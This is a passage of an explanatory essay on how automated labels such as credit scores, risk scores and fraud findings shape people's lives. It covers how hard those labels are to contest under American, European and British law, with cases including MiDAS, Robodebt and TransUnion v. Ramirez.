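Merton also described the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", in which people act on a belief and so make it false. Many labels are meant to work this way. VioGén predicts attacks so that the police can prevent them. In the child protection trial, children had fewer injuries when their caseworkers could see a risk score.

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin predicted which pupils would not finish high school on time. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) describes the lists schools received twice a year, with green, yellow or red beside each pupil's name. Red meant a high risk of dropping out, and a teacher who saw it might have offered the pupil extra help or given up on them.

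*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) analysed nearly a decade of the system's data. Most pupils labelled high-risk graduated on time (70%, compared with about 97% of those labelled low-risk). To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers compared pupils on either side of the cut-off. The high-risk label seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the plausible range ran from a 2% decrease to a 12% increase. The label may have had no effect, but it probably did little harm to pupils near the cut-off. The comparison provides less evidence about pupils at the highest risk.

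The cause of this result is unknown. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the state did not tell schools how to act on the scores or systematically collect data on the help pupils received. Some teachers may have helped pupils because of a red label while others expected less of them, and the two effects would partly cancel out.

Successful warnings make a tool look less accurate. Suppose that 40 of 100 flagged pupils would drop out without help, and that a school persuades 15 of them to stay. Only 25 will drop out, and the tool will seem to have exaggerated the danger. If the school had instead given up on the flagged pupils and 50 had left, the tool would have looked more accurate. Similarly, in medicine, a doctor who withholds treatment because a program predicts an early death may help make the prediction come true. Van Amsterdam, van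 Geloven and colleagues (2023) warn of this problem in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

Wisconsin may not have needed to label individual pupils. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues calculated that the state could have directed help just as effectively using only facts about schools and districts, such as their size, budget and average income. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts.

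## Why is a label hard to contest, even when it is wrong?

When a label helps produce the evidence for it, the office that uses it has little reason to doubt it, and the labelled person may be the only one who objects. Her chance of success depends on what she disputes. The woman with a credit score of 610 could dispute the data behind the score, the inference drawn from that data, or the way someone uses the score.

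| What she disputes | What she might argue | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | "I paid the March card bill on time" | A bank statement |
| Inference | "People with my history repay more often than a 610 implies" | The repayment records of many similar borrowers |
| Use | "A credit score shouldn't decide whether I can rent a flat" | A law, a contract or a change of policy |

American and European law both protect people best against wrong input data. Data such as a bank statement is easy to check, and the person and the institution usually agree on what would count as an error. They may disagree about what would make an inference wrong, partly for mathematical reasons.

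### Why repaying a loan doesn't refute a prediction

Suppose a lender's model gives a borrower a 30% chance of default, and she repays in full. If the model is right, about 70 out of every 100 such borrowers will repay, so her repayment doesn't prove it wrong, nor would a default have proved it right.

Ten borrowers would provide better evidence. If each has a 30% chance of default, independently of the others, the chance that all ten repay is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so ten repayments would suggest that 30% was too high. But the borrower can't see the other nine files, and the lender can but has no particular reason to look. Jeffrey Ewert lost in one Canadian court because he lacked this kind of evidence about other prisoners.

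She can also argue that the model left something out. Perhaps 30% of borrowers with a late payment default, but only 10% of those who paid late because they were in hospital. Both figures can be correct, and she belongs to both groups. The 10% figure describes her more closely, but a lender whose files contain only dates and amounts cannot calculate it.

In California's prison system, people can contest the data behind an automated risk score but not the score itself. The prison department's program, the California Static Risk Assessment, uses a person's criminal record to predict their risk of a felony arrest within three years of release, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 5 means stricter parole supervision and excludes the person from the state's community re-entry programmes. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026),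 anyone who wants to appeal an automated score has to write to the county that reported the criminal history, because the prison department "cannot change" the score. If an employee worked out the score by hand, the person can use the department's ordinary appeal process, but a prisoner with an accurate record has nowhere to contest a score the program produced.

### A credit dispute, step by step

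The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives Americans a free way to correct input data. Suppose the woman's credit report lists a card payment as late, but she is sure she paid on time. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets out most of what happens next.

1. She tells the credit bureau which entry is wrong and sends her bank statement. The bureau can drop the dispute as frivolous, for instance because she gave too little information, but it has to tell her why within five business days of deciding this.
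2. The bureau turns her complaint into a short standard code, such as the one for "not his/hers". It enters the code in e-OSCAR, an online system that bureaus and creditors share.
3. Within five business days of receiving the dispute, the bureau notifies the card company and passes on all the relevant information she sent. The card company checks its own records and replies.
4. The bureau has 30 days to finish, plus up to 15 more if she sends further relevant information during that time.
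5. If the entry turns out to be wrong or incomplete, or nobody can verify it, the bureau corrects or deletes it. Otherwise it stays. She receives the result in writing within five business days.

In principle these rules favour her, because an entry that the card company can't confirm must be removed. But the company checks the entry against its own records, so if a clerk there typed in the wrong date, the company will find the same date and confirm it. The code makes a false confirmation more likely, since it can convey that she disputes a payment date but not that the company's website was down that evening. For years the system didn't carry documents such as her bank statement, according to a 2012 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator.

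If the entry stays, she can add a statement to her file. The bureau may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps her write it, and must mark the entry as disputed in later reports. A landlord may read the statement, but the scoring formula doesn't use it.

The law lets her dispute any "item of information" in her file. A score is not normally one of these, because the bureau calculates it when a lender asks for it. She can therefore dispute the late payment, but not the number of points it took off her score.

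### How often disputes succeed

The best measurement of errors in credit reports is now old. For a December 2012 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people review their credit reports with expert help. Of these people, 26% found a potentially important error and disputed it, 21% got a change to at least one report, 13% saw a credit score change, and about 5% moved into a better risk category, which might have got them a cheaper loan.

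Most of the people who disputed something therefore got their reports changed. They had more help than an ordinary consumer, though, and some of the changes may have been deletions of entries that nobody could verify. In a follow-up published in 2015, the Commission went back to 121 participants with unresolved disputes. Of these, 84 still believed that their reports contained errors, and half of those planned to give up.

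People can also complain to the CFPB about a bureau or a creditor. The agency received 352,400 complaints about financial companies of all kinds in 2019 and more than 6.6 million in 2025, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). About 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints (88%) concerned credit reports and similar files. Companies closed 51% of these with an explanation and 40% with relief other than money, such as a correction. In many complaints, people said that a bureau had simply accepted the creditor's word.

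The total is a poor measure of how common errors are. One person can complain about up to four companies in a single submission, and credit repair firms, which charge people to improve their credit reports, also use the system. The CFPB says language models and AI agents have added further complications.

The bureaus' replies are better evidence of how much attention a complaint gets. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found that bureaus had sent some answers, in nearly identical form, more than 1,000 times. By mid-2025 all three bureaus were taking an average of more than 50 of the 60 days allowed to respond. Around 90% of complainants said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the bureau. Experian confirmed an earlier dispute at least that often, but Equifax did so in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. The three bureaus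 hold files on much the same people, so the gap probably has more to do with how each bureau keeps its records than with what consumers did.

### The car buyer on the terrorist list

Someone who can't get a credit bureau to correct an error can sue, but a federal court will hear the case only if the person has suffered a harm that it recognises. In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer in California. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, which carried an alert that his name matched one on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom American companies may not do business. The dealer refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. When Ramirez asked for his file, the company first sent a copy without the alert, then a separate letter calling his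 name a "potential match".

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of them had no right to sue in federal court. TransUnion had sent businesses reports on 1,853 of them during the seven months the case covered, and those people could claim damages for the alert. The other 6,332 could not, because no business had seen their alerts. The majority compared those alerts to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

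TransUnion also argued that its alerts were misleading but not literally false, since a shared name is a kind of potential match. The court rejected this argument for the 1,853 people. This helps people who want to contest inferences, because a company can't escape liability just by adding a cautious word to a damaging label.

The ruling on the other 6,332 is harder to defend. Justice Kagan, dissenting, asked why it was so speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. A person with a false alert in her file can still ask the bureau to correct it, and a state court may hear her case. But a federal court may not award her damages until the label has harmed her.

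Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, see this as part of a wider mismatch. A model draws on data about many people, so a fault in it usually affects many people, but American courts look for an injury to a particular person. Their example is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a face-recognition error. He could demand changes in how the police used the technology only because he had been the victim. Nobody could have sued simply because the system had learned from biased data.

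### A score as a decision

European law covers far more than credit files. Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed. The right works much as it does in the United States for a wrong payment date, but its effect on an inference is less clear. In the *Nowak* case (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an Irish trainee accountant's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data. But he couldn't use the right to correction to improve his answers, since the script was accurate if it showed what he had written. A credit bureau could similarly argue that a score is accurate if the formula produced it from the right data.

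Article 22 of the GDPR deals with the use of a label. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) points out that the regulation doesn't specify how the organisation should carry out this review.

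Credit bureaus used to argue that Article 22 didn't apply to them, because they only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) tested this argument. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in the law. The bureau would escape Article 22 because it didn't make the decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

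The court's test is close to a legal definition of institutional authority, because it depends on how others treat the label rather than on who made it. A score may count as a decision at a bank that rejects everyone below a cut-off, but not at one whose staff often overrule it. An applicant needs evidence of how often staff overrule the score to show which kind of bank she is dealing with, and usually only the bank has that evidence.

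In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what a credit-scoring company has to explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her the extent to which different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

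A list of changes that would reverse a model's prediction is better than a score and an outline of the method, but it is more useful to someone who wants to pass next time than to someone who thinks the result was wrong. Lyons and colleagues report an objection that such lists assume the original decision was correct. Someone whose record includes another person's unpaid bill needs an appeal, and someone who thinks one small bill isn't evidence of her reliability either way needs a way to challenge the inference.

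### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, two researchers at the University of Oxford, proposed such a way in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). Their right would apply to "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before using one, an organisation would have to justify three things:

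- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision in question;
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could later challenge an inference she considered unreasonable. Such a rule would have required the Polish labour ministry to produce evidence for the points in its untested questionnaire.

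The main objection is that people disagree about what "acceptable" means, as the American fight over credit history in car insurance showed. A regulator would have to settle hundreds of such disputes, and companies would struggle to predict what it would allow. Businesses can also object that the right would expose trade secrets and limit their freedom to form opinions about customers, since a shopkeeper may form such opinions without giving reasons.

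A model can also be statistically reliable and still be badly wrong about one person, so an organisation could pass all three tests without correcting the label she is contesting. The proposal would probably do more good before anyone complains, because an organisation that has to produce evidence in advance may find out that it has none. The Supreme Court of Canada imposed a similar duty on the prison service in Ewert's case.

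### Reforms in Britain and the EU

Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Its version of Article 22 allowed significant decisions without human involvement only under a few exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it, and since February 2026 organisations may generally make such decisions automatically, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. These rules apply unless a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, so having a clerk approve every result without looking should not be enough to avoid them. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account, but it doesn't bind them.

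In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change in the same direction, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The change would make clear that a company can rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the decision. Such a proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments both agree. The EU's AI Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring. Unlike Article 22, that right covers some cases in which a human made the final decision.

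Both changes to Article 22 keep the right to contest a decision but make it easier to automate the decision. More people may therefore have to use the right, which only helps those who know they have something to contest.

### Labels that people can't see

Even a government can lose track of the tools it uses. A 2023 California law requires state agencies to report their high-risk automated systems every year. They reported none in the first year and six in use in the second. Johnson, in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*, notes that some of these were years old. The prison department had been using COMPAS for at least a decade, and the state's employment department had a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people over the 2020 Christmas holidays. The technology department explained that it had questioned agencies more closely in the second year. If an agency's own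 managers didn't recognise that a tool affected people's lives, a prisoner or benefit claimant was unlikely to recognise it either.

Other people know about the tool but can't find out how it works. Houston's school district used a statistical system to rate its teachers and ended some of their contracts partly on that basis. The company behind the system treated its method as a trade secret. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, describe how the teachers' union and a group of teachers went to court and argued that they had too little information to challenge the ratings. In 2017 a federal judge agreed that they had a case under the constitutional right to due process. (Eric Loomis had made a similar argument about COMPAS and lost.)

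In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) tries to measure how much access to evidence matters, using 168 legal challenges to automated decisions from 19 countries. Among the cases that had ended, challengers won or got a substantial settlement in 101 of the 109 where they had obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had obtained none.

The contrast is probably much too strong. Lawyers tend to pursue cases they expect to win, 17 of the 28 cases without evidence were still ongoing, and Stewart coded all of them alone. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People with good cases can usually do that, so the measure of access partly measures the strength of the case. Stewart acknowledges the selection problem and doesn't claim that access caused the successes.

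The study's list of obstacles is more useful than its success rates. A person may get no reason for a decision, or one she can't test. She may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or face an appeal body with no standards for deciding. She may also win and find that nobody changes the record. Rules on explanation remove only the first obstacle. Stewart proposes letting people put altered data into a system to see whether the result changes. A refused borrower could then remove the disputed late payment and find out whether it mattered, instead of relying on whichever changes the company chooses to tell her about, as the Dun & Bradstreet judgment allows.

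### When the person has to prove the label wrong

A person who knows the reason for a label and gets a hearing may still lack the evidence to disprove it. California State University uses a Turnitin program that estimates whether AI wrote a student's essay. The university requires a human to review every flag before it disciplines anyone, and an accused student can present evidence and ask for an independent review. But an innocent student may have little evidence to present. Drafts and notes help if she kept them, but they show only that she could have written the essay herself. According to the California Department of Technology, outside studies have found that such programs wrongly flag some essays, and that non-native English speakers may be at particular risk.

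An American citizen stopped by immigration officers should be in a much stronger position, because a birth certificate is official proof of citizenship. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarises a government privacy document on how the app works. An officer photographs a person, and the app sends the picture to a face-matching service run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP). If the service finds no match, the officer can use the phone to capture fingerprints and search another database.

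News reports that officers may trust the app over a birth certificate trace back to Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. In a statement to the news site 404 Media, which Common Dreams reprinted, Thompson said ICE officials had told the committee that an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status. In Thompson's words, an officer could "ignore evidence of American citizenship—including a birth certificate" if the app identified the person as an alien.

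Thompson's statement is good evidence that officials described the policy that way to Congress, but it is second-hand and comes from an opponent of the app. The ACLU of Maine, a civil liberties group that is also critical of the app, repeats the account with the words "if true". In a fact sheet on Thompson's bill to restrict the app, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats call the app unproven and say that ICE deployed it during beta testing, but they don't mention birth certificates. Thompson's statement also doesn't show how often officers have disregarded a birth certificate.

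There is firmer evidence that the app makes mistakes. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports a CBP official's testimony about a woman officers had detained in Oregon. The app gave two different names for her, both wrong. The officers could tell something was wrong because the names didn't match, but a single scan would have given them no such warning.

A coalition letter published by EPIC (2025), an American privacy organisation, points out that CBP, which developed the app, doesn't treat a face match as conclusive. If there is a problem with a match, CBP checks federal identity documents, such as a passport, which can correct it. So two agencies can use the same technology and give its results very different authority. Under the policy that Thompson described, a match could override a birth certificate, leaving a citizen with little other evidence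 to offer.

More officers may soon face this choice. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE plans to give potentially more than a thousand other agencies a face recognition app that checks immigration status.

### Why institutions want disputes to end

The simplest reason for institutions to limit disputes is cost. The CFPB sent companies about 5.3 million complaints about credit reports and similar files in 2025. Spending an hour on each would occupy roughly 2,700 full-time employees for a year. Consumers pay nothing for a dispute, and a bureau earns most of its money from the businesses that buy reports, so it has little commercial reason to spend that hour. This explains the standard codes and identical replies, though a cheap check that only repeats the error has little value.

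A second worry is that people will abuse the dispute process. A bureau has to delete what nobody can verify in time, so somebody with a bad but accurate record can dispute everything in it and hope that a creditor misses the deadline. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* quotes the CFPB's concern about AI tools that act for consumers, and about businesses that try to raise scores "by disputing accurate information".

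Other borrowers pay when accurate records of default are deleted. In an invented example, 9,000 people with clean records have a 5% default rate, and 1,000 people with a past default have a 30% rate. If 200 people from the riskier group get their records deleted, the apparently clean group grows to 9,200 and its expected defaults rise from 450 to 510, or about 5.5%. A lender that notices the change will charge everyone in that group a little more.

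Since February 2026, people who want to complain to the CFPB about a credit report have first had to read notices telling them to dispute the error with the credit bureau, and to confirm that they are eligible to complain (JD Supra, *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*). The CFPB argues that people who abuse the system delay legitimate complaints. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents consumers' interests, calls the required statements "legally dubious" and expects them to put people off. Both may be right, but a warning notice is little obstacle to a credit repair firm with automated software, and it may well frighten a person who is complaining for the first time. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus raises the same problem, since it would let organisations refuse requests for personal data from people who abuse the right of access.

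Gaming is also a reason not to let people test a model with altered data, because they could search for the answers that produce a good score. Stewart proposes that licensed representatives do the testing where the risks are high. That would make gaming harder but bring back some of the cost.

The best argument for making labels final is that it treats people equally. People who contest labels successfully tend to have time, documents and perhaps a lawyer. If a bank raised the score of every applicant who argued well, two people with the same history would get different results. But refusing all appeals treats people equally only if errors affect everyone equally, and credit scores contain more random error for applicants with short credit files.

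When someone wins a dispute, it would be fairer to correct the rule for everyone it affects, but institutions don't always do this. Several years before the *Ramirez* ruling, Sandra Cortez won a lawsuit against TransUnion over the same kind of false terrorist alert. According to Justice Thomas's dissent in *Ramirez*, the company then started describing people as a "potential match" instead of a "match", but didn't begin comparing birth dates or middle initials.

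## What has made institutions give up a label?

Most disputes change one person's file but not the method that produced the label. A few institutions have given up a method altogether, including Michigan's unemployment agency, the Australian government, Houston's school district and the Arkansas welfare department. None did so willingly, and the people they had labelled got very different amounts back.

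### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide by itself that people had committed fraud. Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the accused, describes the consequences in *Automated Stategraft*. Someone who had received $10,000 in benefits was billed for that amount plus a $40,000 penalty and interest. The system went back over claims from as early as 2007, and the agency sent many notices to old addresses. People who did not appeal within 30 days lost the right to, even if they had never seen the notice.

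According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He appealed in time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it reviewed the information he had sent, declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money.

The 93% error rate often quoted for MiDAS comes from the state's first review. It applies to findings that no human had checked, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* explains. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for everyone who had not appealed.

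| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 6,000 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 12,600 |

The agency reversed findings about half as often when an investigator had been involved, though those cases may have been different from the start. According to the agency, most people whose findings were reversed had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone, so the fraud label was wrong even if they owed money.

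Other people accused of fraud had done nothing wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency took the wages an employer reported for a quarter and spread them evenly over the weeks, so somebody who lost a job halfway through the quarter seemed to have been working while claiming benefits. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in one batch of cases handled by staff to this practice.

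Kohl quotes the company that built MiDAS as saying that officials suggested turning it off only when it had become a big enough issue in the newspapers. In *Automating Public Services*, a study of cancelled systems, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) also credit pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit. The United Auto Workers, a large trade union, was among those behind the suit (Michigan Public, *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims*, 2017). Michigan then passed a law in 2017 requiring that people, not software, make fraud decisions.

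Bauserman and two others had meanwhile sued for damages, arguing that the state had violated their right to due process under Michigan's constitution by taking their property without proper notice or a hearing. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could claim money for this. But according to the State of Michigan (2022), an earlier ruling had limited the case to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that a judge approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,200 people in January 2024, an average of $6,250 before legal fees. Their lawyer said all of them would get back more than they had lost. MiDAS had accused roughly 40,000 people, and most of the others could expect only a refund of whatever the agency had collected. The agency put these refunds at $20.8 million.

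### Debts that never existed in Australia

The Australian government made the same mistake with averages on a larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme looked for people who had received too much in benefits. How much a person may receive depends on what she earns each fortnight, but the government often had only her annual income, so it divided that by 26.

Suppose that in any fortnight a student can receive $500, and loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above $100. (These rules and figures are invented.) From July to December she studies, earns nothing and correctly receives 13 payments of $500. In January she stops claiming and starts a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so her tax record shows $26,000 of income for the year.

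| July to December, per fortnight | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |
| **Debt after 13 fortnights** | **$0** | **$5,850** |

The government would bill her for $5,850 that she never owed. To disprove the debt, she would have to show, possibly years later, in which fortnights she had earned the money. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* notes that the scheme reached back to the financial year 2010–11. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but an expert witness to the commission pointed out in The Conversation that many people on benefits don't have them, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

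ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’* reports that the scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Redden and colleagues find that it survived critical reviews, press coverage and a campaign called Not My Debt before legal challenges finally stopped it.

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that could demand documents, began only in 2022. According to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government produced more than 958,000 documents and 115 witnesses gave evidence. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quotes the commission's conclusion that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports the commission's finding that the scheme's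 conflict with social security law was known from the beginning.

These findings came too late to stop the scheme, but they probably increased the compensation. A class action settled in 2021 had paid out about A$112 million. Lawyers appealed against that settlement in September 2024, a year after the commission reported, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share the money, receiving A$3,800 each on average, and that the scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total. In September 2026 the government was preparing a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

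Even then, people had to register by 6 March 2026 to get any compensation from the settlement, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025).

### Teachers in Houston and home care in Arkansas

Pay records could show that a Robodebt calculation was wrong. The Houston teachers who went to court over their scores had no comparable way to check them, and neither did the school district, because the software company SAS would not show the formula to either of them. Courthouse News reports that the district introduced the scores in 2012 and soon announced that it aimed to dismiss 85% of the teachers rated ineffective.

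According to Education Week (2017), when the case began in 2014 the teachers also argued that the scores were unfair to some of them, such as those whose pupils were still learning English. But the judge let the case go forward in May 2017 on the due process argument. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes a conflict between the teachers' right to due process and the company's "understandable secrecy".

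American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district settled that October, agreeing to stop using the scores and paying $237,000 to cover the union's legal fees. The American Federation of Teachers said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard, so the district could not keep the formula because of the secrecy that had protected it.

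In Arkansas the procedural fault was much easier to repair. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services stopped relying on nurses to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed and began using a formula that sorted people into groups. The people who sued had lost 43% of their hours on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the formula because the department had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it, so he did not have to decide whether anyone was getting too little care.

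The Associated Press (2018) reports that the department responded within days with an emergency rule that allowed the same formula without public notice. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that the state's Supreme Court voted five to two to overturn the contempt finding because it considered the emergency rule compatible with Griffen's order.

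The department moved to a different system after 2018. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyers who fought the formula, describes the replacement as worse in one respect. The new system classified 30% of the people in the programme as ineligible for any care, and many of them lost their care before they could appeal.

### Why these challenges worked

| | In use | Who challenged it | Argument | What people got |
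|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS fraud findings | 2013–2015 | A union, lawyers, federal officials | No proper notice or hearing | $20.8 million in refunds, $20 million in damages for about 3,200 people |
| Robodebt | 2015–2019 | Campaigners and lawyers | No legal basis for the debts | A$112 million, then A$475 million |
| Houston teacher scores | From 2012, formally dropped in 2017 | A teachers' union | Teachers could not check the formula | An end to the scores |
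| Arkansas care formula | 2016–2018 | Disabled residents and their lawyers | No adequate public notice | $460,000 for three people |

In all four cases, one method had harmed many people in the same way. An agency can treat a single false fraud finding as an unlucky exception, but thousands of findings based on averaged wages point to a problem with the formula. A large group can also afford a lawsuit that few people could pay for just to correct their own file. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a similar case over care budgets in Idaho, the lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice.

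The labelled people also had allies, such as unions and lawyers, who could take an institution to court and make it show its evidence. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) recounts that when lawyers in Michigan asked for the evidence behind the fraud findings, neither the agency nor the state could provide any. The arguments that succeeded were mostly about legal authority or procedure, which judges can assess without deciding whether a statistical model is accurate. Poland gave up its job centre profiles in a similar way, after a campaign group obtained the formula and a court objected that the profiling had no basis in statute.

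A failed challenge in Tennessee suggests that having many challengers is not enough to make an institution give up a label. Teachers there sued over scores much like Houston's, at a time when unions across the country were bringing more than a dozen such cases. Midpage's digest of the Houston decision, *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), notes that a federal court upheld the Tennessee scores in 2016 as a blunt but permissible tool. The court applied rational-basis review, which a fairly inaccurate score can pass because the test requires only that officials could reasonably have thought the tool served a legitimate purpose.

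A procedural argument isn't always enough either. Eric Loomis made one much like the Houston teachers' and lost, perhaps because his judge gave other reasons for the sentence, while Houston planned to dismiss teachers because of their scores. Loomis was also challenging only his own sentence, so the court could uphold it without deciding what should happen to everyone else with a COMPAS score.

### How often institutions give up a tool by themselves

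Institutions usually stop using a tool for reasons other than a court case, though court cases are easy to find because they leave a public record. Redden and colleagues identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, and noted the reasons, allowing more than one per system.

| Reason | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that it worked | 31 |
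| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| The agency's own concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |

Agencies most often gave up a label because they themselves doubted the tool was effective. The child welfare department in Illinois, for example, dropped a tool that made errors and described its predictions in alarming terms, such as a child's likelihood of death. Accuracy therefore seems to matter more inside an institution than in court. An agency that wants good predictions has reason to drop a bad tool, while one that mainly wants to save money or collect debts may not do so until it is sued.

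Of the 19 cases counted as legal action, nine were city councils passing bans, mostly on face recognition, and only ten were court challenges. Eight of the ten succeeded, one was still pending, and in one the agency gave up before the hearing. These results don't show how likely a new challenge is to succeed, because the study included only systems that somebody had stopped, which left out most failed challenges. The study also relied heavily on press reports and experts, and probably missed tools that agencies dropped quietly. Of the 61 cases, 18 were bans or moratoriums that came before any confirmed use.

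Johnson and colleagues studied failures as well. They examined 40 campaigns against algorithms, of which 24 had led at least one user to abandon the tool. Most of those organisations did so by choice, and the cases that needed a court or regulator took much longer, often years. Consumer products fell fastest, because their users could see the fault and complain in public. Tools lasted longer when other work depended on them. Arkansas, for instance, had to train people to assess care needs again once it lost its formula. (American mortgage lenders have a similar reason to keep using credit scores.)

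Jordan uses one of the surviving tools to decide which poor families receive cash. The government refuses to publish the signs of poverty the tool uses, so critics have little to test. Spain's VioGén also survived the campaign against it. Johnson and colleagues chose the 40 cases partly because they were well documented, not at random, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate.

An agency that gives up a tool still has the problem the tool was meant to solve. Bridge Michigan reports that the state's unemployment agency paid billions of dollars to real fraudsters during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that an audit found $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes. Nobody has shown that MiDAS would have caught these payments, but an agency facing such losses will soon want another tool, and Michigan budgeted $78 million for a new computer system.

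### What happens to the labels already on file

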